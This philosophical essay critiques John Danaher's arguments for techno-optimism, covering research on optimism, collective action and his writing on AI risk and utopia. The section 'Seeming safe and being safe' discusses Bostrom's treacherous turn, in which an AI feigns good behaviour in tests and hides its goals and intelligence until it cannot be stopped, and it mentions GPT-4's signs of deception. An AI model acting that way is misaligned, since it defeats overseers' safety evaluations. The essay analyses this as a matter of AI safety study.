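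Danaher came to optimism reluctantly. In his 2018 blog post *The Case for Irrational Optimism*, he called himself "a pretty pessimistic person" and gave Bortolotti's theory only "a conditional thumbs up". He could be confident in his abilities, but he often doubted whether his goals were worth pursuing, and he thought he should wait until he had found the right ones.

Four years later he extended the theory to humanity as a whole. He argues that techno-optimists should cultivate the belief that humanity can collectively choose goals that will make good prevail and use technology to reach them. They must then work, individually and together, to build the institutions and technologies this requires. Danaher excludes determinists who just wait for progress. But he gives little attention to the doubt about goals that held him back in 2018, although it should be more serious for eight billion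 people who disagree than for one academic.

### Patients and couples

Danaher cites three bodies of research to show that optimists do better. The broadest is *Optimism and Hope in Chronic Disease*, a 2017 review by Schiavon, Marchetti and colleagues, who narrowed 2,464 search results to 29 studies. They concluded that more optimistic and hopeful people try to behave in healthier ways, and that this contributes to treatment.

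The review classes nine of the 29 studies as randomised controlled trials, but in most of them the researchers measured how optimistic or hopeful people already were and did not assign anyone to be more so. This makes them weaker evidence that optimism causes good health than trials that did. One of the nine followed 999 people aged 65 to 85 in the Dutch city of Arnhem and found that the more optimistic were less likely to die. The researchers picked these people at random from the population, which makes the sample more representative but does not separate the effect of optimism from the effect of already being healthier. In another, 22 war veterans with post-traumatic stress became more hopeful over a year in an outdoor rehabilitation programme, so hope was a result of the treatment.

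The findings also vary. Optimism predicted survival at one year among 101 patients with head and neck cancer, even after the researchers allowed for other factors, but it had no association with death from any cause among 2,967 women with early breast cancer. The diseases differ, but the second study was about thirty times the size of the first.

Most of the optimism studies in the review also don't measure the belief in one's own agency that Danaher wants people to cultivate. Of the 15 studies, 12 used a version of the Life Orientation Test, which asks people whether they agree with statements such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best." Someone can agree with that while believing that they have no control over anything. Bortolotti herself distinguishes the general disposition that the test measures, a fairly stable personality trait, from positive illusions.

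Taylor, Kemeny and colleagues (1992), in *Optimism, Coping, Psychological Distress, and High-Risk Sexual Behavior Among Men at Risk*, studied something closer to that belief. They gave questionnaires to gay and bisexual men in Los Angeles in 1987 and 1988, when many doctors expected most people with HIV to develop AIDS. The analysis covered 550 men who knew their HIV status, 238 positive and 312 negative. Oddly, the men who had tested positive were more optimistic about avoiding AIDS. Among them, the more optimistic men felt more in control and coped more actively. In both groups, optimism was associated with healthier behaviour but not with risky sex, which the researchers checked at two visits about six months apart.

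These correlations could run the other way, since a man who exercises and eats well has some reason to feel safer. The outcomes were mostly coping and reported behaviour, and the researchers had excluded men who already had symptoms. Taylor, Kemeny and colleagues (2000), in *Psychological Resources, Positive Illusions, and Health*, later examined how the disease progressed in men with HIV, and suggested that even unrealistic optimism may protect health. This work is more relevant to Danaher's claim, but it comes from the same research group and is cautiously worded.

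The 1992 study also complicates Bortolotti's distinction between helpful and harmful optimism. One statement on the scale was that the man felt safe because he was already immune to AIDS or would become immune if exposed, and Taylor and colleagues said the scale seemed to reflect a belief in invulnerability. Bortolotti warns people against feeling invulnerable, but in this study the feeling was associated with healthier behaviour. Either feeling invulnerable can sometimes support agency, or the men's sense of control produced the healthier behaviour and the belief in immunity merely accompanied it, and it is hard to tell which from a survey.

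Taylor's studies of women with breast cancer, as Bortolotti describes them, have a similar limit. Many of the women believed that they could personally keep the cancer from returning, and some insisted that they were cured even though their records showed that the disease was progressing. These beliefs were associated with good mental health. That is a benefit in how the women coped, but believing they were cured did not make it true for those whose disease was progressing.

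The best case of a self-fulfilling belief comes from the psychologist Sandra Murray and her colleagues, who studied dating and married couples. People rated their partners' virtues and faults more favourably than the partners rated themselves. Those who idealised their partners were more satisfied and had more stable relationships. The ratings also became more accurate over time, and Murray suggests that this happened because the partners came to see themselves as they were seen and tried to live up to it. Following couples over time helps to show whether the idealisation or the satisfaction came first, but the evidence is still correlational, and a partner's kindness might cause both. Bortolotti also cites a study of long-married couples in which those who saw each other more realistically were happier.

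She reports a clearer failure among students. Those with inflated views of their academic ability felt better at first but earned no better grades than realistic students. Over time they lost self-esteem and interest in their studies, and when they fell short they decided that grades mattered less. Schiavon and colleagues mention in their introduction that optimism seems to protect people against stress that lasts less than a week, but that optimists' immune systems may be more vulnerable when stress is prolonged. Both findings, though not about politics, count against assuming that optimism will sustain an effort lasting decades.

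Even the favourable results show only that optimists do better than other people. Königs's distinction between a better world and a good one applies here, because a patient can cope better than others and still have a miserable year. This kind of evidence therefore fits the improvement view, which Danaher rejects, more easily than it fits his own.

### From one person to everyone

A patient who believes that exercise will help can exercise and get the benefit herself. When many people share a goal, one person's effort makes little difference and most of the benefit goes to others. Confidence can then either encourage or discourage effort. Suppose a town needs 1,000 volunteers to hold back a flood. Someone who expects only 300 to turn up may stay at home because the effort looks hopeless. If she hears that 950 are coming, she has a good reason to join them. If she hears that 3,000 are coming,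 she may stay at home because they will manage without her.

Murray's work on couples suggests how collective belief might succeed. A partner can respond to being admired, and people who trust their neighbours to cooperate may likewise bring out more cooperation. But the climate does not respond to beliefs about it, so optimism can help there only by changing what people do. Part of what people believe in is also technology that somebody else will build.

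McLaren and Markusson describe a discouraging effect of such beliefs in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*. They trace international climate targets through five phases since the 1980s, alongside promises of technologies from nuclear power to carbon removal. They argue that these promises allowed governments to put off cutting emissions by raising expectations of better options later. "For forty years, climate action has been delayed by technological promises," they say in Lancaster University's *Why relying on new technology won’t save the planet*, although they add that the delay was not necessarily intentional.

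Nobody can rerun those forty years without the promises to test this historical argument. Governments had other reasons for delay, including cost and the influence of the fossil fuel industry, and some may have used the promises as an excuse for what they meant to do anyway. But the promises could plausibly have led even rational governments to delay. Suppose that cutting a country's emissions costs 100 today, and that there is a 50% chance that a new method will do it for 20 in ten years. The expected cost of waiting is 60, leaving aside the damage done in the meantime. If the chance of the new method rises to 80%, the expected cost falls to 36, so waiting looks better to a more hopeful government.

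Danaher would answer that this is the passive optimism he rejects. The belief that technology will solve a problem invites people to wait, unlike the belief that we can solve it with technology if we act. The difference is clear in theory, but in practice people can easily move from the second belief to the first. A reader who commented on Danaher's 2018 post raised the related problem that if I adopt a belief because it is useful, I also seem committed to whatever follows from it. For example, a minister who has talked herself into confidence about carbon removal may rely on that confidence when deciding how many coal plants to close.

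Optimism can also lead people to underestimate a danger they share. According to the blog post *Optimism ignorance or hope*, leading epidemiologists warned in January 2020 that the new coronavirus could infect 40–70% of the world's population, while in February people in many European countries put their own risk at around 1%. The two figures may cover different periods, but the gap is very large, and people who think they are safe have little reason to take precautions.

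Pessimists often call for action. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* (Nordgren, 2021) describes several who do. Jem Bendell, a scholar of sustainability leadership, expects "inevitable near-term social collapse" but still thinks people should cut emissions as far as they can and prepare for a radically different way of life. The philosopher Thom Brooks thinks a future environmental catastrophe is inevitable but denies that this is a reason to do nothing. Their calls to action don't prove that readers will act, and Bendell puts more weight on adapting to disaster than on preventing it. Still, both writers show that a person can expect catastrophe without giving up.

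Many people are optimists about one part of a problem and pessimists about another. Nordgren's example is the ecomodernists, who want to protect nature through advanced technology, more intensive farming and denser cities. They are often called techno-optimists, but by one sympathetic account most of them expect warming to pass 2°C and doubt that existing technology or international cooperation will be enough. Their calls for new technology seem to come partly from pessimism about the alternatives. Karpf, in *On technological optimism and technological pragmatism*, would stop arguing over optimism versus pessimism and ask who can change the likely course of events, and how. He describes this approach as made for "worriers and planners".

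### Possible and probable

Even if belief helps, Danaher's argument has a gap. His template requires that good will probably prevail and that technology will probably play a key role. In the modest version, he claims only that this is "at least possible (perhaps probable)". His definition allows this weaker view, since the weak row of his table mentions only possibility, but he cannot reach it as a conclusion using his template.

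Danaher could replace "probably" with "possibly" throughout the template and conclude that weak techno-optimism is correct. But then the conclusion would be too easy to accept, because someone who gives humanity a 1% chance of a good future and a 99% chance of a terrible one could agree with every premise.

Danaher needs people's belief that they can make good prevail to raise the chance that it does, but the chance could rise and still be below 50%. If belief raises it from 2% to 4%, the chance has doubled and failure is still very likely. If belief raises it from 40% to 60%, a society would be right to expect success if its members believed they could bring it about, and failure if they didn't. But Danaher expects collective agency to improve the future only "marginally and probabilistically", and a marginal effect takes the chance past 50% only if it was already close.

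He may not need that much, because the belief he recommends is that we *can* make good prevail. But pessimists can believe this too. A smoker may be sure she can quit and also expect, from experience, that she won't. Similarly, someone can think humanity is able to build the right institutions but probably never will. That person accepts Danaher's claims about possibility and agency, and might agree that confidence helps, but it would be strange to call them an optimist.

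Weak optimism has a further problem. If it requires only that good could prevail, then weak pessimism should require only that bad could prevail, and nearly everyone would be both a weak optimist and a weak pessimist. Danaher sees that he needs a tie-breaker and suggests a "curious asymmetry" between the two stances. If people can help bring about the good future, then perhaps they ought to be optimistic, because optimism will encourage them to work for it.

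This is a practical reason for optimism, not evidence that things will go well. It also breaks the tie only if optimism produces more useful effort than pessimism, which may depend on the task. A researcher who faces years of failed experiments probably needs confidence that the work can succeed, but an engineer who checks a reactor for faults should keep thinking about how it could fail. Like the possibility of success, the possibility of disaster gives people a reason to act, and they can prevent a predicted disaster by heeding the warning.

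People can have good reason to act without believing that they will probably succeed. Suppose a joint effort requires giving up 1 unit of value and raises the chance of a good future from 5% to 6%, and a good future is worth 1,000 units more than the alternative. The effort gains 10 units on average, so it is well worth making even though it will probably fail. Believing in success is useful here only if people need that belief to motivate them.

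Hope might supply the motivation instead. Rioux (2022), in *Hope as a Source of Grit*, argues that hope can help people persevere in long and difficult projects, partly through a "risk-inclined" pattern of attention. In decision theory, a risk-inclined person gives the best outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. Someone like this could keep working for a good future, and so do most of what Danaher asks, even while thinking that good probably won't prevail.

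## How the paper fits with Danaher's work on AI risk and utopia

Danaher's modest defence depends on people being able to steer technology by acting together, and artificial intelligence could reduce their ability to do so. He has written about AI for more than ten years, but *Techno-Optimism* hardly mentions it. He gives existential threats, meaning threats of extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects, as one reason why optimists about the present are cautious, and cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* there without discussing it. He mentions a hypothetical AI that could influence the past only as an example of superstition.

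The most important remark comes in Danaher's discussion of what technology is, where he cites the philosopher David Gunkel and allows that robots and AI may be replacements for human agency and not just its tools. He does not say how this would affect his own argument, although two of the four claims in his modest version are that the future depends on collective human agency and that optimism helps by making people act. Both claims become weaker as machines decide more. Suppose optimism would raise the chance of a good future by 10 percentage points if human choices determined everything. If they determined only a fifth of what matters, the same optimism might add about 2 points.

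Danaher's good society needs one system to generate ideas and another to select the beneficial ones, so it matters which of these tasks machines take over. The University of Galway's *Dr. John Danaher* page lists a 2025 paper, written with Anil Sena Bayindir, called "Why We Should Recognise AI as an Inventor". His modest optimism could still hold if machines had most of the ideas, provided that people still chose among them. It would be hard to defend if machines also did the choosing and nobody could overrule them.

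This problem doesn't affect an optimist who expects wise machines to look after us, because that kind of optimism never relied on human agency. AI could therefore undermine the active optimism that Danaher defends without affecting the passive kind, which he thinks may be irrational. He could reply that people are still free to decide how much control to hand over. That is a good reply for now, but it makes his defence depend on how likely people are to lose control, and how soon.

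### Seeming safe and being safe

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), Danaher examined one step in Bostrom's argument that an AI far more intelligent than humans could pursue goals disastrous for them. Critics suggested keeping such an AI in a sealed environment, testing it many times, and releasing it only if it behaved well. Bostrom answered that an AI with hostile goals would have good reason to behave well until it was too strong to stop. He called this the "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in the tests does not show that the AI is safe.

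Danaher noticed that some religious philosophers, called sceptical theists, defend belief in God in a similar way. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer suffering in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. He argued that the deer's pain seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, and that this is evidence against God. Sceptical theists reply that we can't conclude this from how things seem, because God may have reasons beyond our understanding. Like Bostrom, they argue that appearances are a poor guide when judging a mind far superior to ours.

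Critics of sceptical theism say that it leads to moral paralysis. Someone who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree should obviously help, but a sceptical theist cannot rule out that the child's suffering serves a greater good. Danaher looks for a similar problem in Bostrom's position. An AI that can hide its goals can also hide its intelligence, so a dangerous AI might already exist. For example, Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson, a computer system that played a television quiz, may have been hiding its intelligence until it had a chance to act.

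Danaher draws two opposite arguments from this and declines to choose between them. The first, a reductio, holds that suspecting Watson is absurd, so Bostrom should abandon or revise the treacherous turn. That would discredit only this part of his case, and people could still worry about AI for other reasons. The second accepts the treacherous turn and concludes that Bostrom is not worried enough, and that people should shut down all AI research and hope no system has already deceived them.

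A third possibility is that the treacherous turn makes a test worthless without making the AI any more likely to be dangerous. A test result is evidence of safety only if a safe AI is more likely to produce it than an unsafe one. Suppose that 10% of AIs of some kind are unsafe, and that safe ones always pass the test. If half of the unsafe ones fail, an AI that passes has only about a 5% chance of being unsafe. If every unsafe one passes by pretending to be safe, the chance stays at 10%. The right response is to look for other evidence, though that may be hard to find, since Bostrom thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could also disguise its thoughts from programmers who inspect them. But shutting everything down is justified only if the risk was high enough to begin with, and the treacherous turn gives no reason to think it was.

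Danaher supports the reductio by comparing Bostrom with David Hume, who argued that past sunrises cannot prove that the sun will rise tomorrow. People accept Hume's logic and sensibly ignore it. But the sun does not change its behavior when watched, as drivers do near speed cameras. Judging drivers by their speed at the camera would be an ordinary mistake about evidence, and Bostrom worries that people testing AI will make the same kind of mistake. His worry does not require suspicion of Watson, unless there is reason to think that a quiz machine could plan a deception.

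The worry has also become more practical since 2015. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) describes the treacherous turn as an increasingly difficult obstacle to evaluating the safety of the most advanced models. He adds that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had already shown signs of skill at deception in isolated and fairly harmless cases.

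### The same standard for hope and fear

As part of the reductio, Danaher complained of an "absurdly low modal standard" in the debate about AI risk, meaning that people give great weight to outlandish scenarios merely because they are possible. Seven years later, he allowed the mere possibility of a good future to support weak techno-optimism, and even suggested that the "merest possibility" of escaping a dying universe might be all we have to stave off pessimism. It is hard to see why remote possibilities should count for so much more when they are good than when they are bad.

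Danaher can reply that he never endorsed the reductio, and that he ended the 2015 paper by asking what the standard ought to be. He might add that in 2022 he used possibility to justify an attitude that helps people act, without predicting success. But someone who takes precautions against a treacherous AI also acts on a possibility without predicting it, so if the low standard is acceptable for optimists, it should be acceptable for Bostrom.

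Danaher gives a better standard in a footnote to the 2015 paper, where he says that an infinitesimal probability of existential catastrophe does not deserve to be taken seriously, but that a risk of 5% or 10% might, given what is at stake. Königs's 20% chance of extinction plainly meets that standard. If the same standard applied to hope, an optimist would have to argue that a good future has more than a tiny chance. Escaping into another universe would probably not meet it. Agency-based optimism might, but Danaher would need at least a rough estimate of the odds, and he doubts that anyone can see more than a few years ahead.

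### Near and distant risks

In 2023, Danaher returned to AI risk in a commentary with Henrik Sætra, a frequent co-author. That spring, prominent researchers had signed open letters warning that AI could endanger humanity, and many specialists in AI ethics had objected. In a remark that Häggström quotes, Meredith Whittaker dismissed the danger as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Others, such as Timnit Gebru, argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms like discrimination. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* calls this the "Distraction Argument".

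Sætra and Danaher suggested that the two sides borrow the risk matrix from ordinary risk management. A risk matrix is a grid on which an organisation places each risk by its likelihood and potential damage. They tentatively rated runaway AI that causes human extinction as low likelihood and very high impact, and biased AI systems as extremely high likelihood but lower impact. They stressed that these ratings were illustrative and that proper analysis might change them substantially.

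Once an organisation has assessed a risk, it can tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else, or stop the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher compare AI to a chemical company that faces spills today and also has a business model that cannot last. A competent board would deal with both problems in proportion to their risk. Sætra and Danaher also saw that some critics would refuse to take part, because choosing which risks to measure is itself political.

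The matrix supplies the measure of harm that Danaher's 2022 table of techno-optimist views lacks, but it is too crude to compare extinction with other harms well. If a committee scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, runaway AI might score 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which makes 10. Biased systems might score 5 and 3, which makes 15, and so rank as the greater risk. Yet few people think that everyone's death is only five-thirds as bad as discrimination. The committee would need realistic figures for the harm, and it would have to argue about values again to choose them.

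The case for handling both kinds of risk together is stronger than the matrix. Häggström cites two preliminary studies from 2023 that bear on the distraction argument. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources over the rest of that year, after the warnings about extinction, though it cannot show that the warnings caused the gain, since GPT-4 was released at about the same time. In the other, an experiment, people who first read about AI safety concerns became more willing to support work on present harms. Neither study is conclusive, but both count against assuming that concern for one risk must detract from concern for the other.

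People who accept both risks may still disagree about priorities. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in 2025. They said they took short-term and long-term risks seriously, but they wanted public debate to concentrate on accountability rather than hypothetical superintelligence.

Häggström mainly objects to Sætra and Danaher's vocabulary. Like many others, they contrast short-term with long-term risks. In 2020, the most respected forecast put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. He argues that it has become misleading to call something "long-term" if many leading experts think it may happen this decade.

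This strengthens the argument for dealing with both risks, since a board that expects both problems within ten years has less excuse for postponing either. But it also shows that the matrix needs a time period, because "low likelihood" is vague without one. A 10% chance of disaster spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% a year, while the same chance over a decade is about 1% a year and leaves far less time to act.

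Häggström also gives reasons to doubt the word "low". He argues that AI progress may become far faster once AI systems can do AI research as well as people. The leading companies want very capable systems to have goals compatible with human welfare, but in his view nobody had presented a convincing plan for ensuring this as of 2024. He does not quantify the danger, and he admits that nearly every step of the argument is uncertain. But anyone who accepts both the short timelines and the lack of a plan would have trouble leaving runaway AI at the low end of the grid.

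Short timelines are also a problem for Danaher's optimism, because people would have to build the institutions it requires before the decisive AI systems arrive. If the estimates Häggström cites are right, people had less than ten years from 2024 to do so, which is little time for the collective effort Danaher has in mind.

### A retreat into games

People could also lose their influence gradually, without any AI turning against them. Danaher had predicted something like this in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). "Human obsolescence is imminent," he wrote, and human activity is becoming "less and less relevant" to our well-being and the fate of the planet. He thought this was a reason for optimism, and his leaflet for the book promised an "intellectually respectable form of techno-optimism". He defends four propositions:

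1. Automating work is possible and desirable, because work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they do not always appreciate.
2. Automation in the rest of life threatens human flourishing, so people need to manage it carefully.
3. People could respond by merging with machines in a "Cyborg Utopia", but this is less attractive than it first appears.
4. They could instead build a "Virtual Utopia" and retreat into virtual worlds, which Danaher thinks is the better choice.

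Under the second proposition, he warns that machines can block human achievement, monopolise people's attention and manipulate them. He also warns that machines can make the world so hard to understand that people become superstitious about technology, as critics say techno-optimists are, and can turn people into "moral patients", who passively receive benefits but no longer bring about change.

The Dublin Review of Books' *What are we going to do?* (2019) explains why Danaher prefers the virtual option. Cyborgs might live longer and explore space, but they would depend too much on technology and would still have to work. In the virtual utopia, machines would produce what people need, and people would devote themselves to games and crafts. Danaher argues that the line between real and virtual is less clear than we suppose. A game can involve real achievement. Chess players, for example, still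 take pride in winning, although computers play far better than they do.

The reviewer, John Fanning, doubted that machines were displacing workers any faster than before. He also thought Danaher relied too heavily on a Gallup poll that found only 15% of workers worldwide were "engaged" by their work. These doubts concern how soon the problem will arise and how bad work is. A more serious difficulty is that games give people agency inside the game but not over the world that supports it. A player who builds a virtual city uses real skill, but somebody or something else runs the power stations and decides what the machines may do. If most people retreat into games and machines handle the rest, they will be moral patients in the respect that matters most for their future.

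This conflicts with Danaher's call, three years later, for techno-optimists to build institutions that select good ideas and turn them into technology. He also wanted humanity to organise itself around large utopian projects, which players could hardly do from inside a game. He could answer that people can give up work without giving up politics, and that they might take a greater part in politics with more free time. But then the virtual utopia depends on an active political life outside it, which weakens the case for retreating from reality.

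### Optimism and utopia

In his 2023 reply to Sorgner, Danaher explains what kind of utopia he has in mind. Sorgner fears that people who believe in an ideal society will force it on others and sacrifice the present for a future that never comes. Danaher agrees with this criticism of blueprint utopians, who design the ideal society in detail, as Plato does in the *Republic*, and then try to build it. Following the philosopher Christopher Yorke, he distinguishes them from "horizonal" utopians, whose approach he prefers. Horizonal utopians want a society that stays open and keeps exploring new possibilities, with no final design. Oscar Wilde's image of a traveller who lands in Utopia, sees a better country and sets sail again illustrates the idea.

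For Danaher, transhumanism needs both optimism and utopianism to be a compelling view. The optimist believes that technology can help good prevail, and the horizonal utopian gives people a direction to keep moving in. This partly answers a difficulty with agency-based optimism, which requires people to choose valuable goals together. Billions of people might agree on institutions that let them try different ways of living, even though they will never agree on one ideal society.

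Danaher's idea of a horizonal society does not fit perfectly with his account of optimism. Such a society is always looking for something better, which sounds more like the improvement view of optimism that he rejects. Continual exploration does not guarantee that good outweighs bad at any point along the way, so he needs a separate reason to think the good does outweigh the bad if he is to be an optimist in his own sense.

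In the same reply, Danaher defends optimism about the present by citing surveys in which most people say they are satisfied with their lives. He argues that individuals are the best authorities on how well their own lives are going, and that pessimists who call happy people deluded have no better claim to know. This supports present optimism more directly than graphs of falling poverty, which show only improvement. But in 2019 Danaher had argued that "you really should hate your job, even if you enjoy it right now". People can be right about their lives as a whole and wrong about their jobs, but he needs to explain why their satisfaction is decisive about the former and mistaken about the latter.

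The horizonal view also gives Danaher a reason to worry about AI that he does not develop in the reply. He says a horizonal society needs experimentation and "creative destruction". It can recover from most failed experiments, but not from extinction. Someone who values open possibilities should therefore be especially unwilling to learn about dangerous AI by trial and error, even if the chance of disaster is low.
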